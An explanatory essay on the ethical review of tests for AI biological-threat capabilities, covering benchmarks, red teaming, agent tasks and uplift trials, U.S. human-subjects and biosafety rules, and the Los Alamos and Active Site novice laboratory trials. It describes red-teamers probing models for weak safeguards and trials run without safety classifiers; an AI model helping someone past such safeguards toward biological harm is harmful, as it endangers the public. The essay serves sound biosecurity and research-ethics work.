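# Ethical review of tests for AI biological-threat capabilities

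## What the tests are and who might review them

AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups test whether AI systems could help someone cause biological harm, for instance by guiding an untrained person through work on a pathogen. Some of these tests, called capability evaluations, measure what the AI system itself can do in areas of biology that someone could misuse. Others measure what a person can do with the system's help. Either kind of test may harm participants, cause an accident that spreads beyond the laboratory or, if done carelessly, leave behind information that a malicious reader could use. Universities and hospitals have long had committees that weigh such risks, but the committees' remits come from medicine and laboratory biology and fit some tests of AI systems better than others.

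### Why anyone runs them

The tests exist because AI systems might give untrained people some of the skill needed to make biological weapons, and lack of skill is one of the main things that stops them. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, with other executives and scientists, signed an open letter warning that the knowledge barriers could "meaningfully erode". Many developers have also published safety frameworks that commit them to biological testing, as noted in the *Issue Brief* on reporting such tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Governments also run tests, and the United Kingdom set up an institute for the purpose in November 2023.

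Test results inform decisions about safeguards, access, monitoring, deployment and release, according to the programme of NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a forum for evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A developer that finds its system too helpful might train it to refuse certain requests, restrict who may use it, watch for suspicious use, or not release it. Scores can also determine which tier of a company's safety policy applies to a system, or whether it crosses a regulatory threshold. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, which builds such tests, warns that this gives developers a reason to want low scores.

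A wrong result can therefore matter a good deal. A test that exaggerates the danger leads to unnecessary restrictions on a useful system, while one that misses a real danger may lead the developer to release a system that helps someone start an epidemic. SecureBio considers the second error far worse.

NTI states that none of these evaluations measures biological risk directly. To infer risk from even an accurate score, an evaluator has to specify who the attacker is, which version of the system the attacker can reach, and by what route harm would follow. The evaluator then has to show that the tested ability removes a real obstacle on that route or makes the harm worse. For example, access to a system with extensive virology knowledge changes little for a person who has no laboratory.

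Evaluators often want to know what the system could do at its worst, so they run many of the tests before the developer adds protections. This complicates review because testers, and sometimes participants, work with a less restricted system than the public will ever see.

### The kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which an AI system receives a score. The items may be multiple-choice questions on textbook biology, open questions that an expert grades, or harmful requests that a well-protected system ought to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum groups all of these together in its taxonomy of biological tests. A benchmark tests only the AI system, but people have to write the questions and may also have to answer them to provide a human score. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, virologists answered questions in their own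 areas of expertise. Benchmarks are cheap by the standards of the field. SecureBio estimates that building one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and each later run on a new system costs a fraction of that.

In red teaming, experts probe an AI system for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. They converse with it, follow up on its answers and change their approach when it refuses, often while acting out an attempt at misuse. The Forum classes this as a test of the AI system, which makes the experts testers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, instead groups red teaming with uplift studies among the methods that "heavily involve human subjects". The difference matters for ethical review because a committee that protects research participants has little to do if the red-teamers are employees doing their jobs.

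In automated agent tasks, an AI agent must carry a biological task through several steps without a person's help and produce a finished piece of work. An agent is an AI system that can plan, use software tools and act on the results. Evaluators test the AI model together with its tools and instructions because the combination can do more than the model alone. ABC-Bench, one of the examples in the review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, includes tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. These tests need no human participants. They can also involve physical laboratory work. In follow-up experiments to ABC-Bench, a laboratory robot assembled real DNA by running scripts that an AI system had written.

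The remaining kinds of test involve human participants. Uplift is the gain in a person's or group's performance from using an AI system rather than other resources. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have AI access with people who have only the internet. The comparison group is essential because much biological information is already online. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research relies too heavily on benchmarks and red teaming and should measure how much AI adds to people's ability to cause harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement, and a trial may find that AI access made no difference.

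Participants in a written or computer-based uplift trial answer questions, analyse data or draft a plan for a hypothetical attack, without handling biological material. Graders then compare the two groups' work. The trial tests a person and an AI system working together. These trials can also overlap with red-teaming. The Forum lists a RAND study of planning for biological attacks as both a red-team exercise and a controlled study, because teams played attackers with and without AI assistance.

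A laboratory uplift trial makes the same comparison in a laboratory, where participants must pipette, culture and troubleshoot themselves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, distinguishes "real uplift risk" in hands-on work from gains in knowledge on paper, because a person who can describe a protocol may still be unable to perform it. The organisers can use a proxy task, which is harmless but needs the same skills as a dangerous one. In one randomised trial, 153 participants attempted laboratory work that modelled parts of a virology workflow. SecureBio ranks well-run trials like these as the most convincing evidence short of an actual incident. However, a large trial costs millions of dollars, and the group expects researchers to repeat them perhaps once a year, which is far too rarely to cover every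 new AI system.

Chan and colleagues caution against directly comparing uplift estimates from different study designs, which range from written questions to laboratory work. The same caution applies to ethical review, because approval of a written quiz is almost no evidence of whether novices should be growing cells.

### The review bodies

To protect participants, covered research on people needs approval from a committee called an institutional review board (IRB). In the United States, IRBs work under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research. It covers only some of these tests, depending on who funds them and whether they meet its definitions. The conditions for approval in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* are almost entirely about participants. Researchers must minimise the risks to them, select them fairly, obtain their informed consent, protect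 their privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the data for signs of harm.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews laboratory work with hazardous or recombinant biological material to protect people in the laboratory and its surroundings. Recombinant material contains genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. Institutions that receive National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for such work must have an IBC review nearly all their research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, including projects NIH does not fund. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes adding naturally occurring pathogens and toxins to what IBCs review, and the draft policy is open for comment until 19 October 2026. Under the draft, committee members would have to be able to identify risks to staff, public health and the environment, and at least two would have to come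 from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Committees would also assess the training and expertise of the people doing the work, which would be awkward for a trial that recruits people because they have neither.

Dual-use review protects the public from misuse of research. It has traditionally covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier U.S. rules on DURC and on enhanced pathogens. The new policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is roughly work that makes a biological agent more harmful and could have significant negative consequences for society. If research might fall into that category, the lead scientist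 and an institutional review entity of at least five subject experts first analyse its risks and benefits. If a funding agency is considering the proposal, they also prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and an independent national body then makes a recommendation to the agency. Much of this system is not yet in place, as the national body is due by mid-October 2026 and the institutional entities by mid-January 2027.

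This review would not cover most tests of AI systems. The policy covers research with a biological agent and permits purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Institutions without federal funding are encouraged, but not required, to follow it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) had proposed extending federal dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector. The 2026 policy does not go that far, although the White House is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

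### Participants and outsiders

The largest harm one of these tests could cause would be to people who take no part in it. In a laboratory trial with novices, a participant might splash something in an eye, feel humiliated by failure or find that the organisers have mishandled personal data. An IRB knows how to deal with these ordinary risks. But the trial could also endanger the public. A participant might later misuse the skills he learned, a stranger might follow instructions in a leaked transcript, or a badly designed trial might reassure a developer who should have been alarmed. Each of these may be very unlikely, but they expose millions of people who have not been asked for their consent.

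Under the Common Rule's approval criteria, an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* (2021) reproduces the same sentence from the health department's version of the regulation. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example, which suggests that the drafters wanted to stop boards from blocking studies whose findings might be politically unwelcome. That aim is sensible for most social and medical research, but the rule skews the review of a test of biological-threat capabilities, because the board may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit while leaving its misuse out of the risks.

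The criteria tell the board to weigh "risks to subjects", and a stranger who might fall ill years later is not a subject on any ordinary reading. That holds even if, as one could argue, the sentence applies only to the study's findings and not to a dangerous skill that a participant learns.

The other bodies don't fully fill the gap either. An IBC considers risks outside the laboratory, but mainly from accidents, and it needs biological material to review. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) observe that traditional biosafety practice pays more attention to common, smaller harms than to rare and enormous ones, and argue that AI evaluations should put pandemic-scale harm first. Dual-use review is the closest match, and the 2026 policy counts information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, among the possible consequences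 for society. But a set of dangerous questions on a company's server contains no biological agent, so the reviewers best placed to judge the hazard would not normally see it.

How much this matters depends on the test. A multiple-choice quiz on college biology poses no threat, and a proxy task with a harmless organism may teach its participants little more than an undergraduate practical would. But evaluators have good reason to move away from such mild material. SecureBio points out that a valid test should resemble the threat as closely as possible, which can mean keeping the questions entirely private and giving up outside scrutiny. A test that is more informative about the danger is therefore likely to be more hazardous to run and harder for outsiders to check.

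The table sets the kinds of test against the bodies that might review them, with the question each pairing raises.

| Kind of test | IRB (participants) | IBC (workers and surroundings) | Dual-use review (the public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Are experts who write or answer the questions human subjects? | Does anyone check the answers in a laboratory? | Who reviews a hazardous question set if no biological agent is involved? |
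| Red teaming | Are the red-teamers staff or participants? | Does anyone try out the system's advice at the bench? | Who decides what the red team may record and share? |
| Automated agent tasks | Does any person take part? | Does the agent control real equipment or materials? | Does a design matter if nobody builds it? |
| Written or computer-based uplift trial | Does a privately funded trial need approval? | Is there anything for the committee to review? | Could participants leave with a workable plan? |
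| Laboratory uplift trial | What must novices know before they consent? | Which materials may untrained people handle? | Does a harmless proxy task remove the risk of misuse? |

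## When the rules on human-subjects research apply

An uplift trial may need IRB approval at one organisation but no approval at another, even if the participants do the same work. In the United States, the Common Rule applies only to work with a federal connection, although some institutions and at least one state extend it to other work. The work must also count as research involving human subjects, and it must not be exempt or be an operational national-security activity. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out these conditions in *Protection of Human Subjects*, and none of them depends on how dangerous the knowledge involved might be.

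### Who must comply

The rule covers research on people that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that department or agency has adopted the rule. The federal connection is usually funding. An AI company that pays for its own trial and runs it with its own staff is therefore outside the rule, even if the trial is very hazardous. In a letter about a state bill, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) quoted a national bioethics commission's warning that "an unknown amount of nonfederally funded research is completely unregulated" under the federal system.

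The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own requirement for IRB review, which can apply to private companies but concerns medical products. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, which uses federal agencies' current term for AI, explains that AI software may count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A test of whether a general chatbot helps novices grow viruses would not normally fall under the FDA's requirement.

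It is harder to tell whether the rule covers shared projects, such as a trial that a company pays for while a federal institute lends it staff and a set of restricted questions. The rule covers research that an agency supports, but its definitions do not specify how much help counts as support. The head of the agency makes the final decision on whether an activity is covered, and that decision must be consistent with the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind U.S. research ethics.

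Institutions that carry out federally supported research must give a written assurance that they will follow the rule. Some also apply it to research without federal money. GBMC, a hospital in Maryland, does this to protect all its participants equally. According to Harvard University's *Member Handbook*, the university's IRB has jurisdiction over all human research that employees and students do as part of their university work or with university property. A Harvard professor who ran a company's uplift trial in a university laboratory would need IRB review, but she might not if she advised the company in her own time and on its premises.

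Maryland has closed much of the remaining gap by law. Its statute requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, regardless of any limits those regulations set on which research they cover (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*). The Maryland Attorney General concluded that this removes the funding limit but keeps the federal exemptions. The state also uses the federal definitions of "research" and "human subject" (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001*). An AI company that runs a trial in Maryland therefore faces much the same test for whether the rules apply as a federally funded university.

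The Maryland Attorney General can ask a court to stop an unlawful study. IRBs in the state must show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential or privileged information, so a board that discusses hazardous material would need to be careful about what it records. The section of Maryland law that extends the federal rules does not mention online trials. It is unclear whether a California company that recruits people in Baltimore to use a chatbot at home is conducting research in Maryland.

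### Research or product testing

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and the definition includes testing and evaluation. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule by calling its study an evaluation. Whether a test counts as research depends on what it is designed to find out. A developer might give twenty employees a new model for an afternoon to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards, which is a question about one product. If it randomises 200 strangers to find out whether language models help novices in a laboratory, it wants a result that also applies to other products. Many tests fall between these two cases, since a result about one model is also some evidence about similar models.

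The hardest case is an internal test that the company later publishes. Hospitals face a similar problem when they try out changes to their own care and staff ask whether writing up the results turns the project into research. In its guidance, the U.S. health department (HHS) calls an intention to publish an "insufficient criterion" for deciding this. NIH's *QA QI vs. Research* (2026) likewise allows staff to publish a quality-improvement project without going to an IRB, if the publication makes clear what kind of project it was.

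A project with a practical purpose can still be research. HHS gives the example of a hospital that introduces an untested treatment both to improve care and to gather scientific evidence of how well it works.

By the same reasoning, a company that tests a model to decide whether to release it does not turn the test into research by later describing it in the model's safety documentation. If the staff planned from the start to settle a question for the whole field, the test was probably research, even if it also informed the release decision. A sample size chosen for statistical power, outside academic co-authors and conclusions about AI in general would all suggest research, although the regulation lists none of them. The hospital guidance is only an analogy, because a hospital improving its own wards has a fairly clear local purpose, whereas an AI company may want a single trial to check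 its product, inform regulators and advance the science.

The uncertainty matters because federally supported research that needs an IRB's approval cannot begin until the institution has certified that the board approved it. A team that runs a product test and later decides it was research cannot get approval retroactively.

Academics who later analyse the company's data may be doing research of their own, but this is unlikely to bring the original test before a board, and by then the participants have already done whatever was risky. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) advises the health secretary on these rules. Its *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that collecting data for another purpose is not itself research under the current framework, and that later use of such data is often exempt.

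### Human subjects

A living person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses or analyses it. They are also a subject if the investigator obtains or generates private information that identifies them. Intervention includes changing a person's environment for research purposes, so giving an AI system to half the participants and withholding it from the rest would count.

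The definition of a human subject covers people "about whom" an investigator obtains information. An expert who writes a virology question gives the investigator information about viruses. If the same expert also takes the finished test, she gives the investigator information about her own performance, which probably makes her a subject.

Institutions have some leeway in interpreting the definition. The University of Washington has widened its interpretation to include some AI research on data without names attached, because researchers might be able to identify the people the data came from.

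### Exemptions

Some research on people is exempt from full IRB review even when it is federally funded. One exemption covers research that involves only surveys, interviews, tests of knowledge or ability, or observation of public behaviour. Another covers "benign behavioral interventions", in which adults agree to do something brief and harmless while the investigator collects answers from them or records them. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different noise conditions. The activity must also be painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to offend or embarrass participants or do them lasting harm.

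Both exemptions come with a privacy condition, which investigators can meet in any of three ways:

- They record the answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants.
- They establish that a leak of the answers would not expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, careers, education or reputations.
- They keep identifiable records and have an IRB carry out a limited review, which considers only privacy and confidentiality.

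Investigators should not decide for themselves that their work is exempt. The Maryland Attorney General cites federal advice that an institution should have a clear policy on who makes this decision, and that the people who make it should know the regulations well.

### National-security activities

The definition of research excludes "authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national-security missions. Each agency determines which of its activities qualify. A test of biological-threat capabilities may well serve national security, but the exclusion applies only if the test is also operational. The regulation names the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency as examples of agencies that may adopt it, so its drafters evidently expected such agencies to do research that it covers.

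If intelligence analysts tried out a model to investigate a particular suspected plot, the exclusion would probably apply. A randomised trial of novices, with results meant for publication, looks much more like research. An agency could classify many tests either way. It must normally publish a notice when it waives the rule for a study, but not when it uses the exclusion, so outsiders may never learn that it did.

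### Five cases

A company that scores its new model on a fixed set of biology questions has no human subjects, and would not need an IRB's approval even if the government funded the test. That could change if the questions came from real users' conversations and the company could tell who the users were, because it might then be using identifiable private information. It could also change if the company studied how its expert graders disagreed, since it would be collecting information about the graders.

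Contractors who red-team a model are normally not subjects, because the company wants to know what the model does. They might become subjects if the company compared how much dangerous advice biologists and laypeople could extract, and treated the difference as a finding about the people. A search for weaknesses can become such a comparison when someone later studies the logs. The regulation does not say when the contractors' status would change, and whether the comparison counted as research would depend on its purpose.

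When virologists answer benchmark questions to provide a human score, they are probably subjects, because the score describes their performance. Even if the investigators care only about the difficulty of the questions, they still obtain and analyse each person's answers, so it would be safer to treat the virologists as subjects. The work is also likely to be research if the benchmark is for the whole field. A federally funded study of this kind would probably qualify for the exemption for tests, but its organisers should consider the participants' reputations, since a virologist who scored below a chatbot in her own speciality might not want her colleagues to know. The organisers can avoid this problem by recording the answers without names, or they can ask an IRB for a limited review.

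A privately funded written uplift trial has human subjects and is usually research, but the Common Rule does not require a board to approve it. If a university with a broad policy takes part, or the company runs the trial in Maryland, the main question is whether an exemption applies. The exemption for tests fits poorly because it covers only research limited to interactions such as tests and surveys, and this trial also gives some participants an AI system. The exemption for benign interventions might fit, because an adult who spends an afternoon answering biology questions with a chatbot is doing something close to the regulation's example of solving puzzles.

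Someone who spends several weeks drafting a plan for a hypothetical attack is in a different position. The regulation sets no time limit for "brief", but several weeks is hard to describe that way, and a reviewer could reasonably expect planning mass murder to upset some people. A leaked attack plan with a participant's name on it could also get him fired or investigated by the police, so the organisers would need to remove the names or obtain a limited review.

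The meaning of "harmless" is less clear in such a trial. Most reviewers would probably take it to mean harmless to the participants, because the regulation's examples and its other conditions concern the participants' own experience. A reviewer might instead argue that an activity is not harmless if it teaches someone part of the process of making a weapon. On the first reading, a short trial with dangerous content could be exempt, and if a board looked at it at all, it might consider only privacy.

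A laboratory trial at a federal facility such as Los Alamos is the simplest case. The government conducts or supports the work, the participants are subjects, and the trial is research if it is meant to inform the field. The exemption for benign interventions does not apply, because bench work over days or weeks is not brief and involves physical hazards, and because the investigators assess what participants produce at the bench as well as what they say or write. If the responsible department has adopted the Common Rule, the trial needs an IRB's approval unless the agency waives the requirement or classifies the work as operational.

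### What an IRB decides

An IRB has at least five members, including someone from a scientific field, someone from outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse permission. Listed kinds of research qualify for a faster procedure if they pose no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than that of daily life or routine examinations. One experienced member can then approve the study alone, but only the full board can reject it. A board can also send someone to observe the research and suspend a study that has led to unexpected serious harm to subjects.

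The board can approve a study only if it finds that the study meets all the criteria in section 46.111 of the regulation. Once the investigators have minimised the risks to subjects, the board weighs the remaining risks against any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the expected knowledge. In a laboratory uplift trial, a board might ask whether the investigators could answer the same question with a safer organism and whether novices will understand the hazards before they sign. Under the criteria on fair selection and consent, it would also ask whether the organisers' own students or employees feel free to refuse.

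### Why approval may not cover misuse

SACHRP expected most IRBs reviewing AI research to interpret the clause excluding long-range effects from their assessment of risks as ruling out protections against harm to groups, such as the reinforcement of existing bias. Like the approval criteria, the consent rules count benefits more broadly than risks, since investigators must tell participants about benefits to themselves or others, but only about risks to themselves. SACHRP concluded that AI research gains from this discrepancy because its most important harms fall on groups. The committee was concerned with profiling and discrimination, but the point applies at least as strongly to biological misuse, which could harm the general public.

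AI-specific guidance may not prompt a board to consider misuse. The University of Washington's guidance for medical research groups the main risks of AI into accuracy, bias, privacy and transparency, and does not include the risk that someone uses an AI system to make a weapon. This omission is sensible in guidance about patients and their data, but a board that relied on this guidance to review an uplift trial could miss the largest danger.

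SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) found that IRBs regularly consider risks to people other than the subjects, and recommended that boards try to reduce those risks, since nothing in the regulation forbids it. The regulation's general provisions mention such people only in requiring institutions to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". HHS cautions that the committee's documents are advisory and do not represent the department's official views.

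To keep the task manageable, SACHRP proposed that boards consider how probable, large and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly it follows from the research (its "causal proximity"). A board should consider the harm when a participant infects a relative, for example, because it follows closely from the research. The committee would treat a harm that depends on a chain of later events as too remote to consider, even if it was foreseeable.

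Misuse after an uplift trial would usually count as remote under this proposal, because a participant would have to remember what he learned, decide to hurt people, obtain the materials and succeed. The board could therefore leave this harm out of its review, even though it could be enormous and is foreseeable, since fear of it is the reason for running the trial. As a result, a study can have full IRB approval although nobody has asked whether participants will leave with dangerous skills, or whether a published transcript would help an attacker. Readers can infer even less from an exemption, because a board may not have weighed the risks to the participants either.

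There is a reasonable case for not asking IRBs to review distant harms. *Bystanders and ethical review of research* argues that the burden of prior review is justified for subjects because good science and humane treatment have sometimes conflicted, and this has led to serious abuses. That history does not involve bystanders in the same way. The number of possible bystanders also has no obvious limit, so a board that had to anticipate every distant effect would delay and discourage much research.

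This argument is persuasive for research in general but weaker for uplift trials. Misuse is the subject of these trials, so reviewers would not have to search for far-fetched consequences. It is still doubtful that a committee assembled to protect participants is the right body to judge the risk of biological weapons. The Common Rule lets an IRB invite outside experts, who can advise but not vote, and lets an institution's officials stop a study that the board has approved. An institution could use these powers to bring in a specialist on misuse, but the rule does not require it to.

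### Review outside the United States

Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union has a single equivalent of the Common Rule. UK law requires ethics approval for certain studies, such as trials of medicines, and the National Health Service generally requires it for research that recruits its patients. University committees review most other academic research on people because the university or the funder requires it. EU law requires ethical review of medicine trials, but member states set their own rules for much other research. A private company that gave healthy volunteers a written uplift test might therefore need no ethics approval in the UK, and could face different requirements in different EU countries. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, must also declare whether their results could be misused, which the Common Rule's approval criteria do not require.

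The Common Rule covers research abroad that receives U.S. federal support, so it can apply to studies in Europe. The funding agency may accept the foreign country's procedures instead if it finds that they protect participants at least as well.

Ethics review in Canada and Australia can cover harm to people outside the study. SACHRP cites Canada's national policy statement, which recognises that research may harm "participants or others". Under Australia's national statement, committees that review transplants of animal tissue into humans must consider unknown risks to public safety, and the statement warns of catastrophic harm if an animal infection passes to people. Like a laboratory uplift trial, such a transplant carries a small chance of causing an epidemic among people who never agreed to take part.

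## Laboratory trials with novices

Two groups have published detailed accounts of trials in which people with little or no laboratory experience attempted real biological work with help from AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten of its own employees, and Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial with 153 people. Neither trial showed a clear advantage from AI. Both had approval from a board that protects research participants, and both used low-risk materials in place of dangerous ones. These substitutes made the trials fairly safe to run but limit what the results can show about a real attack.

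### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos researchers asked participants to put DNA into common laboratory bacteria so that the bacteria would produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the task as a reasonable proxy for procedures that a malicious person might need. None of the ten participants had worked in a wet lab, a laboratory for handling biological material and chemicals. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. The task took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

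On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. Mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins by their mass, confirmed proinsulin for only three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group. The groups differ by one or two people on each count, which could easily be chance.

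Staff also helped participants who got stuck, for example by working out another prompt with them. This let the researchers see how people used the AI in more parts of the task, but it means the internet group's results don't show what novices can do with the internet alone.

When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the project with OpenAI, the plan was to test experts using GPT-4o, a model that handles images and speech as well as text. In early sessions, volunteers found the voice and video distracting, and they repeatedly received instructions from the model to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The final study instead used text and recruited people without laboratory experience. Such a change matters to a review board because a safety plan written for working biologists would be inadequate for people who have never used the equipment.

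### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether AI helps novices with the skills behind reverse genetics, which here means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields.

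Participants worked alone on five tasks. Staff told them what to achieve but gave them no protocols, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the tasks made up the core of the workflow, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
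| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the difference for growing cells comes close (p = 0.059) and is significant among participants who attended nearly all sessions. The AI group also tended to get further through each task, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

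Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely to succeed) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a multiplier of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so these estimates deserve less weight than the main outcome of a larger trial would have had.

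### Protecting the participants

The Los Alamos human-subjects board approved the pilot before anyone enrolled. Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the Active Site protocol and every amendment. Participants in both trials gave written consent.

Novices cannot easily give informed consent to laboratory work because they know little about what can go wrong. Active Site required participants to complete safety training online and in person, and excluded anyone who could not. But participants consented before any study procedures began, so they probably agreed to take part before learning much about the hazards. It was therefore important that they could leave later without penalty.

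The training also had to teach participants to work safely without teaching them how to do the tasks, since the trial was meant to measure whether they could work out the tasks for themselves. They received no instruction on the laboratory equipment beyond the safety training. Some were also following bad advice from the models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A safety plan therefore cannot assume that participants will follow a sensible protocol.

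The Los Alamos team proposes a good rule for trial materials. None should be hazardous, and no probable mistake should be able to create a hazardous one. Supplying two harmless chemicals that become dangerous when mixed would break the rule, even if the instructions don't involve mixing them. In a trial like Active Site's, organisers would have to apply the rule to the whole inventory, because a novice might choose any item in it.

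Supervision is a second layer of protection. The Los Alamos researchers recommend watching participants at all times and deciding beforehand when an observer should step in. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that trained safety officers continuously oversaw participants.

Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. Its recruitment and consent materials told them they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had already spent. The hourly pay is reasonable for a study that asked for up to 156 hours over a summer. The bonus is more questionable, because a participant who became uneasy in the seventh week would have had a financial reason to stay. Whether that amounts to undue pressure depends on the size of the bonus, which the methods description does not give. Smaller weekly bonuses would encourage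 attendance and make leaving less costly.

The Los Alamos researchers suggest that paying participants could imitate a real attacker's motivation, but they warn against paying so much that the payment becomes coercive or makes participants feel indebted. A large prize for success would also give novices a reason to rush their laboratory work.

Los Alamos recruited its own staff, who may have worried that refusing would annoy a manager. Organisers can reduce this pressure by keeping managers out of recruitment and not telling them who declined.

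Active Site also had to protect a large amount of personal data, since it recorded participants' conversations with the AI, their searches and their screen time. It gave them pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". Pseudonyms help, but people often tell chatbots about themselves, which could still identify them, and a leaked conversation about making viruses could cause a participant problems with an employer.

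Failing may also make participants doubt their ability, a smaller harm that reviewers might overlook. About 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks after up to eight weeks of work. Organisers should tell people at the start that they are likely to fail, and explain afterwards that failure is weak evidence about their ability.

### Models without safety classifiers

The AI models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, which are separate systems that screen conversations and block hazardous requests or answers. A classifier that blocked questions about growing viruses would have hidden part of what the models could do. The models may still have refused some requests, because developers also train them to refuse.

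The low-risk materials in the laboratory did not limit what participants could ask. Someone growing harmless cells could have asked about a dangerous virus in the same conversation.

Some of the trial's controls would have reduced this risk. Participants could reach the models only on study devices and during study hours, and software recorded what they did. These controls mainly kept the two groups comparable, but they could also have deterred misuse or helped staff detect it. Detection would have required someone to read the conversations promptly, and the AI group sent more than 1,500 prompts a day, an average of 23 per person. One compromise would be to leave a classifier running to alert staff to worrying conversations without blocking any answers.

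Trial organizers could also screen participants. Active Site recruited through universities, social media and community events. Its published eligibility criteria cover age, availability, English and lack of laboratory experience, but do not include a background check. Los Alamos had presumably vetted its employees when it hired them. Vetting everyone would make misuse less likely, but it would intrude on participants' privacy and make the sample less like the general public. It seems proportionate if the model has few safeguards and could substantially help with a weapon, and excessive if the model is already freely available.

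### The advisory board and its funders

Active Site had an advisory board as well as an IRB. The board's experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Their work covered some of the risks to outsiders that an IRB may not review.

Two of the trial's three funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues list ten board members in their acknowledgements and state that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. However, the board had authority over publication, so these two funders had a say in whether the public would see the results.

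The Forum's place on the board is the greater concern, because its members include companies whose models were in the trial. If the researchers had found that AI greatly helps novices make viruses, those companies might have faced pressure to restrict their products or delay new ones. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also helped with the trial's design and operations.

Nothing in the published account suggests that the Forum influenced the decision, and two members out of ten could not have outvoted the others. But Hong and colleagues do not explain how the board made decisions, whether one member could block publication, or whether the funders' representatives recused themselves. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which made it harder to change the question to suit a funder but would not have stopped the board from withholding unwelcome results.

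The board was therefore separate from the research team but not fully independent of people with an interest in the result. A funder's representative can still be useful on such a board, since someone from the AI industry may know which safeguards are practical, but that person can advise without taking part in the decision to publish. At a minimum, the researchers should report who took part in the decision and whether anyone objected.

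The relationship between Los Alamos and OpenAI raises a milder version of the same question. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), OpenAI supplied the models being tested and information about how they worked, but the laboratory's own research programme funded the study.

### Biosafety review

Neither paper reports review by an institutional biosafety committee in its methods. Hong and colleagues thank such a committee in their acknowledgements, which readers could easily miss. Active Site states in its summary of the trial that the committee approved the protocol and all amendments.

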